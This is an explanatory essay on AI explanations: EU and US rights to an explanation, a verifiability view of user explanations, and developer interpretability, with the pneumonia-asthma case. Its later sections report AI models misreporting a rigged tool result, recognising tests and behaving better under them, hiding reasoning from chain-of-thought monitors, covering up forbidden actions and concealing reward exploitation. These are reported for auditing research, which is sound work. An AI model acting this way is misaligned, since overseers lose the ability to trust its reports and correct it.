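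Caseworkers in many welfare systems already give people reasons for decisions about them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now there was nobody to call.

Vredenburgh argues that an institution that can't describe its rules even roughly may not use them to impose serious harms or to distribute things to which people are entitled, if that leaves people unable to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use it. Vredenburgh points out that US law treats credit as an entitlement. If credit is an entitlement, our bank would have to give up its opaque score if it couldn't tell applicants what they need to do,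 even if the score was more accurate than the points table.

Automating only the approvals may keep part of the benefit. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee assesses the rest without help from AI, so anyone whose claim fails can get a reason from the person who rejected it. A bank could likewise approve high-scoring applicants automatically and leave the rest to its loan officers. But the officers would then decide every case that could end in a refusal, with whatever errors and prejudices led the bank to want a score.

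Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. The arguments so far partly support this view, because they justify giving people different kinds of information. Citizens who want to check how officials use power can do a great deal with information about the system's design. Someone planning a career or disputing a refusal needs to know what affects the output, but neither they nor the citizens need the network's weights.

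### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how EU law has turned this view into a right. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled for CK. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough,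 although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK challenged the city's refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

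The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her showed that her credit was very good, the opposite of what the phone company had acted on. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information she could demand.

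Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that this gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". Its main reason was that people who don't understand why a system decided against them can't effectively use their rights to express their views and contest the decision. This is close to Vredenburgh's argument about correcting mistakes.

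The agency therefore has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. An account based on equal weighting was no use if the agency had reached its result in some other way, and the Court said the agency must explain how it really reached that result.

A complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. Our bank's points table might well meet this standard, but the 941 weights in the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained would not.

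The Court also said that the Vienna court could accept an account of the extent to which a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A bank might tell our applicant that it would have approved her with an income of €35,000. That alone may not be enough, because it leaves out the missed payment, and the Court also requires that she be able to understand which data the bank used.

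A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. CK may still have to rely on a judge to check the agency's account instead of comparing other people's scores herself. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), informed the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment in a circular that March.

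### Four legal duties compared

Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency can still be covered when someone else makes the final decision, because the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business draws strongly on it. But if our loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, the bank may have no duty under this provision.

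The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive fills much of that gap. EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) gives credit applicants a right to an explanation whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. It also gives them a right to have a person at the lender review the assessment and the decision. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

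Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, including those used in recruitment and education as well as those that assess creditworthiness. The operator must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, which is closer to an account of the whole decision than of the model. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will often add little for consumer credit. It probably wouldn't cover a points table that bank staff wrote by hand, since the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules set by people.

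It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the European Commission's original proposal, the delay covered parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears not to have changed. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, and an operator could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply.

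The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders since the 1970s to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and regulators don't accept a model's complexity as an excuse.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
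| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision; a chance to give her views; human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
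| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | The specific principal reasons |

These rights belong to the person who received the decision, so they do little for the wider public, to whom Lazar thinks explanations are owed. They also mostly help after the decision is made. The GDPR is a partial exception because it requires organisations to provide information about the logic of automated decisions when they collect people's data, which could help those people plan.

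The US duty has the simplest trigger but requires the least detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. Our applicant's letter could therefore list her missed payment, her income and her length of employment. She could check whether those facts were right, but she wouldn't learn that one more year in her job would have been enough for approval.

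## The view that users need only what lets them check the answer

Before the bank sends our applicant a letter explaining why it refused her, the loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone in this position only so far as it lets them verify the output, that is, check whether it is correct with less effort than doing the task themselves. On this view, an account of how the system reached its output is no use to the officer unless it makes the output easier to check.

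Fok and Weld's standard for success is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. Users can improve on their unaided work simply by copying a system that is better than they are, so that improvement doesn't show that an explanation helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### A path through a maze

Suppose a system is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, the user can trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system draws its route on the maze, the user can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall, and needs to solve the maze only if it does.

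Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists how much weight it gave to age and other factors. A judge may find the weights sensible but can't tell from them whether this defendant will reoffend. That also depends on later events, which the judge can't foresee and the system has no data on.

Fok and Weld compare the maze with NP-complete problems. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once. Mazes are far easier for a computer, but people face a similar gap between finding a route and checking one.

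A user can confirm that the maze has a solution by checking a valid route, but an invalid route doesn't prove that it has none. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation much less useful. If the user has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would be enough, though the user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

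Explanations in the same format can be useful for one question and not for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't settle whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform both the system alone and unaided people. In three more, they outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the output and the system's confidence. The remaining five were clear successes, and they were the only ones in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer.

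The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations on their own, after the studies' results had been published. All five successes also involved mazes or questions with definite answers, so the list can't fully separate the effects of the explanation and the task.

Supporters of this view accept that an explanation sometimes exposes an obvious mistake. If a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But a system can also reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons or a correct one for bad reasons. A user who notices a bad reason may reject a correct answer, and at best has to start the task again.

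### Why faithfulness hardly matters here

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to how the answer was reached matters less than whether it lets the user verify the answer. For example, a person may guess the way out of a maze and work out the route afterwards. The route is an unfaithful account of how they found the exit, but it still proves that they were right. A printout of a large model's weights, by contrast, is faithful but doesn't help the user check an answer.

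This view doesn't contradict Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction. The judge could be misled because the explanation is persuasive and the judge has no way to check the prediction.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases. Engineers who debug a system and auditors who inspect it want to know whether it will work on new cases. Checking that one answer is right doesn't show that the next will be, so they may well need a faithful account of how the system works.

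### When a checking user adds anything

The accuracy formula given earlier shows how good a check has to be. With *p* for the system's accuracy, *a* for the share of its right outputs that the user accepts and *r* for the user's error recovery, it reads

accuracy together = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The system alone scores *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides shows that the user improves on it only if

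(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the user corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the user spoils a correct answer. Suppose the user rejects 5% of correct answers and each system below produces 2,000 outputs.

| | 60% accurate system | 95% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Right outputs the user rejects | 60 | 95 |
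| Wrong outputs | 800 | 100 |
| Error recovery needed to improve on the system | more than 7.5% | more than 95% |
| Accuracy together if the user corrects half the errors | 77% | 92.75% |

The same user raises the weaker system's accuracy by 17 points and lowers the stronger system's by more than two. If a system is more than about 95.2% accurate, this user makes the results worse even if they correct every error. A user who corrects every error of a 99% accurate system improves the results only if they reject fewer than one in 99 of its right answers.

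To have a high *r*, a user must find the right answer as well as recognise the system's errors. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is wrong. Using the system raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for such decisions, users who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones should never expect to beat a system that does better than chance. If the system is 70% accurate and the user follows a random 70% of its outputs, 58% of the decisions will be right on average. They also show that anyone who follows less than 80% of the outputs of a 90% accurate system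 will do worse than the system, however carefully they choose which ones to override.

The more accurate a system is, the more reliable a check on it has to be. Following a line through a maze may be reliable enough, since people will rarely mistake a valid route for an invalid one, but a loan officer's feeling that a score looks wrong probably isn't. An explanation that only makes users more suspicious of a very accurate system is likely to do harm.

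This calculation gives all errors equal weight. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, we multiply the left side of the inequality by ten, and our user needs to correct only 9.5% of the errors from the 95% accurate system. A hospital might therefore want a pharmacist to check an excellent dosing system, even if the checks made the final doses slightly less accurate overall.

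A system's errors can become harder to spot as it improves. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on maths and factual questions. Other language models read the justification for each answer and judged whether the answer was right. The scoring gave right and wrong answers equal weight, so that a rater couldn't score well by accepting everything. The more accurate models tended to be harder to check, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers.

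Zhu and colleagues looked at one model's wrong answers to school maths problems, using only answers that had fooled raters who saw them without a justification. When raters also saw the justification, they caught 72% of these wrong answers from the model before it was trained on preferences between responses, but only 60% from the model after that training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and therefore more convincing.

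### What a check costs

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have little reason to read it, and may do the task themselves or accept the output.

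Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

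On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve these mazes themselves. They had expected the path to reduce overreliance on 25 by 25 mazes, but found no clear effect. On 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and participants got more answers right.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants saw the path as a written list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted on the maze. The list contained the same information, but on the medium and large mazes these participants accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path. They did no better than people who had no explanation.

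In an exploratory experiment, the suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and software that can detect an illegal move could withhold the answer instead. Still, the result suggests that people will reject an output if they can easily see that it is wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent, because they had more to gain from checking. If a system is right 80% of the time, copying it earns an average of 40 cents a maze at the higher rate, so even a perfect check adds only 10 cents. At the lower rate, it adds a fifth of a cent. Users also have less reason to check a system as it gets more accurate. At 95% accuracy, a perfect check would add 2.5 cents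 at the higher rate.

In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This supports the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

These experiments also support Fok and Weld's view of faithfulness. The AI was simulated, so the path didn't reflect any actual reasoning, but it still helped people catch errors. However, the stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake in the explanation, which a loan officer can't count on. Later experiments with more realistic tasks have had mixed results.

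### Answers that nobody can check

Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details, for which a system makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the prediction is right in only one case, but no explanation based on those details could have shown a loan officer which one. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge users by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the system or their own judgment, rather than by how each case turned out.

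The officer can still use the points table to easily check that the sum is correct and that the applicant did miss a payment. If the record is wrong, the score is too, but even when the record is right, the officer doesn't know whether the applicant would repay.

Other judgments have no agreed answer, even in hindsight. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, uses the example of a system that calls someone a good job candidate. Members of a hiring committee may disagree about what makes a candidate good, and even if the person they hire does well, someone they rejected might have done better. Telling the committee which features the system favoured doesn't settle whether the candidate is good, because the members would still want to know why those features should count.

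Robbins also thinks an explanation has no ethical value when people have an independent way to check the output. If a system says a mole is cancerous, a doctor can do a biopsy. Together with Fok and Weld's theory, this would leave explanations a role only where the explanation itself provides the check. That seems too strict, since a biopsy takes time and involves cutting the patient. An explanation could be worth having if it helped the doctor see which moles didn't need a biopsy.

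In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reject the theory more directly. They prove that a perfectly rational person who could see all the relevant details of a case would gain nothing from an explanation, because the system computes the explanation from those details and its own output. Explanations can help in practice because real people don't make full use of what they see. So an explanation might improve a decision by drawing attention to something useful, even if it doesn't show whether the output is right. For example, a loan officer who learns that the score depended heavily on income might ask whether the applicant's pay is about to change.

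Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that influenced the system's output raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because people with explanations did no better than the system alone. Highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by about 7 points, which weakens the evidence for Guo and colleagues because much of the benefit may have come from something other than the information in the highlights.

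### Knowing when the system will fail next

Someone who can easily check every output has little need to predict a system's mistakes. But a driver in a partly self-driving car can't check every decision the car makes, and has to know in advance when to watch more closely. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a system can do. Faithfulness therefore matters more for regular use of a system than for a single decision.

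Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. A model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its answer, for instance, and the observer would then predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

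(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% would score 25%, since that is a quarter of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, the explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women because it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

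The observers were language models, so people might benefit more or less. They predicted what a model would answer, but users care more about when it will be wrong. Even so, the results show that an explanation can give an observer information about future cases that checking one answer would not.

### Checks beyond the user's skill

A route through a maze is easy to check because everyone knows that walls are solid. A proof in advanced mathematics may be just as conclusive, but only to someone who can follow it. Fok and Weld recognise this limit, citing research showing that a group can solve a maths problem if just one member finds the answer and demonstrates it to others who know enough to recognise that it is correct. US rules on medical software include a similar test of whether health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

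Whether an output can be checked depends on who receives it. A radiologist may be able to check a diagnosis that the patient can't. People who most need help with a task are often the least able to check the result.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small study with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of maths and reading. The students judged answers to competition maths problems correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% of the time with one. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it doesn't show that justifications did harm, but they clearly weren't much help. Language models that judged the same answers without reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the justifications. Zhu and colleagues infer that a justification is most useful when it gives people something they couldn't work out for themselves.

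Helping users check an answer is harder with factual questions, because a justification often consists of further claims that the user would also have to check. Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style didn't consistently help raters, but they did better when a stronger language model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. However, users who can't check the claims can't check those marks either, so they have to rely on the stronger model.

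## The view that developers need understanding most

Some researchers hold that the people who most need to understand an AI system are those who can change it. A user who can't check an answer depends on the developers to have found the system's faults beforehand. Even a user who can check can correct only one answer at a time, while a developer who finds the cause of an error can prevent it for every user. These researchers' best-known example is a model for pneumonia patients that did very well in tests but might have sent high-risk patients home.

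### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large US healthcare project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a neural network was the most accurate. On one set of patients, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

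Another model in the project, less accurate than the network, learned if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

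The rule was true of patients who had received that care, but the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who should receive it. A model that rated people with asthma as low-risk could have kept them out of hospital, and without treatment their risk was much higher than average.

Testing the model on patients held back from training would not have revealed this fault. Those patients had received the same care, so most of those with asthma survived and the model's low risk ratings counted as good predictions. A model that treated asthma as dangerous would probably have scored slightly worse. London proposes clinical trials for such problems, but a trial could have exposed this fault only by sending people with asthma home. Caruana adds that the same model would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care.

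The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they knew about the pattern only because it appeared as a rule in a different model. They couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received intensive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy lowered risk. So they chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

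Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a model that works rather like the bank's points table, except that each input contributes along a curve instead of at a fixed rate, and some pairs of inputs make a joint contribution:

risk score = baseline + a curve for each input + a joint term for each chosen pair

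The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the score, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7 and raises an otherwise average patient's risk to at least 23%. A doctor could view each of the model's 56 terms as a graph, and the model was slightly more accurate than the less readable models Caruana and colleagues compared it with.

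The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The heart rate graph had an odd gap, which led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

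Caruana and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the asthma term, or an expert could redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The expert would have to judge how much asthma should raise it, because the data include few people with asthma who went without prompt care. The paper reports no results for an edited model. Caruana later warned that removing asthma from the data would not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as wheezing, might stand in for it without anyone noticing.

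### Why developers and users ask different things

A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient wants to know whether the low rating is right, while the developer wants to know what produced it, which other patients it affects and what to change.

A small readable model can help with both. Caruana and colleagues also built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and for each patient they sorted the model's terms by how much each added to the predicted risk. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. A doctor can check that count against the records and use it to plan the patient's discharge.

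Large language models rarely allow this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how its researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. They have also traced how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which, together with the feature for "capital", leads to the answer Austin.

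This tells a developer that the model combines two facts instead of repeating a memorised sentence, which helps the developer predict where else it might succeed or fail. It does little for the user who asked the question, because the path would have looked just as orderly if the model had wrongly linked Dallas to Oklahoma and answered Oklahoma City. The user can check the answer faster in an atlas.

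A correct answer can still involve behavior that is a problem for the developer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The researchers' analysis suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that figure afterwards. This doesn't matter to a user who only wanted the sum, but it matters to the developer because a model that misreports what its tools return may do so when the tool is right and its own answer is wrong.

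### Amodei's argument and what became of it

The pneumonia researchers could reject a network they didn't understand because they had a readable model that was nearly as good. Companies that build large language models have no such substitute. Amodei argues that many of the risks of these models come from their opacity, and quotes a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers who don't know the mechanisms can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They also can't list the ways users might trick a model into giving dangerous help, so they have to find each one by trial.

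Deception is the hardest case for tests of behaviour, because a deceptive system might behave well to pass. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. Amodei wants developers to be able to scan a model for a wide range of faults, treat it with further training and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI. Amodei's essay set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. Amodei also worried that AI was advancing too fast for the research to keep up.

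Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument and is open about it. He writes that Anthropic will try to sell interpretability in industries that value explanations. One of his examples also conflates the needs of developers with those of applicants. He says that opacity legally prevents the use of these models in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. But US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a map of the model's features would not by itself supply them.

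Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

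Lindsey gives practical reasons. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. As recently as 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception in truly real-world conditions. The practical need for insight has therefore grown while two leading teams have stopped making complete understanding their main goal.

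### What looking inside has added to audits

Developers test a model's behaviour before releasing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an apparently perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend), but could tell when it was being tested.

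The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed addresses this by turning a network's internal activity into text. One copy of the language model receives the numbers from a single layer and writes a short description of them. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, which the researchers measure as

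share recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

Their descriptions recovered between 60% and 80%.

The researchers used the method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Counting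 the language switches would have shown how common the problem was, but not where to look for its source.

The researchers also checked 16 sets of tests for signs that the model had recognised them. They sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions at those points treated the situation as a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of the 16 sets, and in seven of those ten the model had never written that it might be facing a test. Auditors can use this to decide which good results to doubt. However, the measure is crude. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the measure flagged.

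The descriptions also contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and then confirm them by other means, such as changing the prompt or searching the training data. Developers can run these checks, but a user who received such a description along with an answer could not tell which parts were invented.

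Examining a model's internals can also show that a fix has failed. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then quiz it to check the result, but a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined openly available models that other researchers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. They found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

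How often auditors need these tools is less clear. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, but only some of them used interpretability productively. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a similar task, using a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it did. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes identified the cause without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. But when agents had just the part of the training data that contained the relevant documents, a simple search worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Outside auditors may not have the data, so they could gain more from such tools than the developer does.

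### Repairs without a diagnosis

Developers often fix a system by giving it new data and testing it again, without learning why it failed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this for ten known faults of language models, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried to improve on it. The best methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents could reduce a fault without anyone having to identify the mechanism behind it first.

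These were faults that researchers had already described and could measure. No benchmark covered the belief that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because nobody had thought of it. Retesting can also mislead. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that models trained on situations close to those in one of the company's tests misbehaved less in that test but no less in separate audits. The training had made the test less useful as a warning. Other material, including stories about AI systems behaving well, did improve behaviour in new situations, but that remedy was also new training data, which the researchers judged by its results. The sceptics therefore have a good case about repairing faults, but a weaker one about finding faults that nobody has thought to test for.

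Explanations don't always reveal such faults either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on misleading signals they had planted in the data. They tested whether feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation would reveal this dependence to someone who didn't know the signal. The methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not depend on. LIME did better with the classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host", but those words are easy to recognize as irrelevant to religion.

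Maps of features have a similar weakness. In the task with the concealed aim, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave agents a tool that broke the model's activity into features. The tool found a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd preferences, but none for the aim that connected those preferences, and it did not reliably help the agents find the cause.

People found the asthma rule because the rule-based model was short enough to read and a few doctors knew how hospitals treated asthma. A team can inspect 56 graphs in an afternoon, but with 30 million features someone has to choose where to look, and that choice depends on what they already suspect.

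### Users who repair a system themselves

Users who can change the system need some of the same understanding as developers. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built a program that sorts messages by topic and shows which words led to each choice. A user who disagrees can add or remove words or change how much each one counts, and the program adjusts its predictions.

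Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people, who sorted messages about hockey and baseball. One group used the full program, and the other used a version without the explanations, which they could correct only by labelling messages. People with the full program scored 52% higher on a measure of how well they understood the system, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

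The gain in efficiency makes sense because labeling a message as hockey gives the program only one more example, from which it has to work out what matters, while telling it that "goalie" is a hockey word affects how it classifies every message containing that word. Unlike a path through a maze, this kind of explanation has to be faithful, because raising the weight of a word that the program doesn't use would change nothing. Kulesza and colleagues could offer faithful explanations because their program used a simple method that weighs words separately, whereas nobody can edit a large language model so directly.

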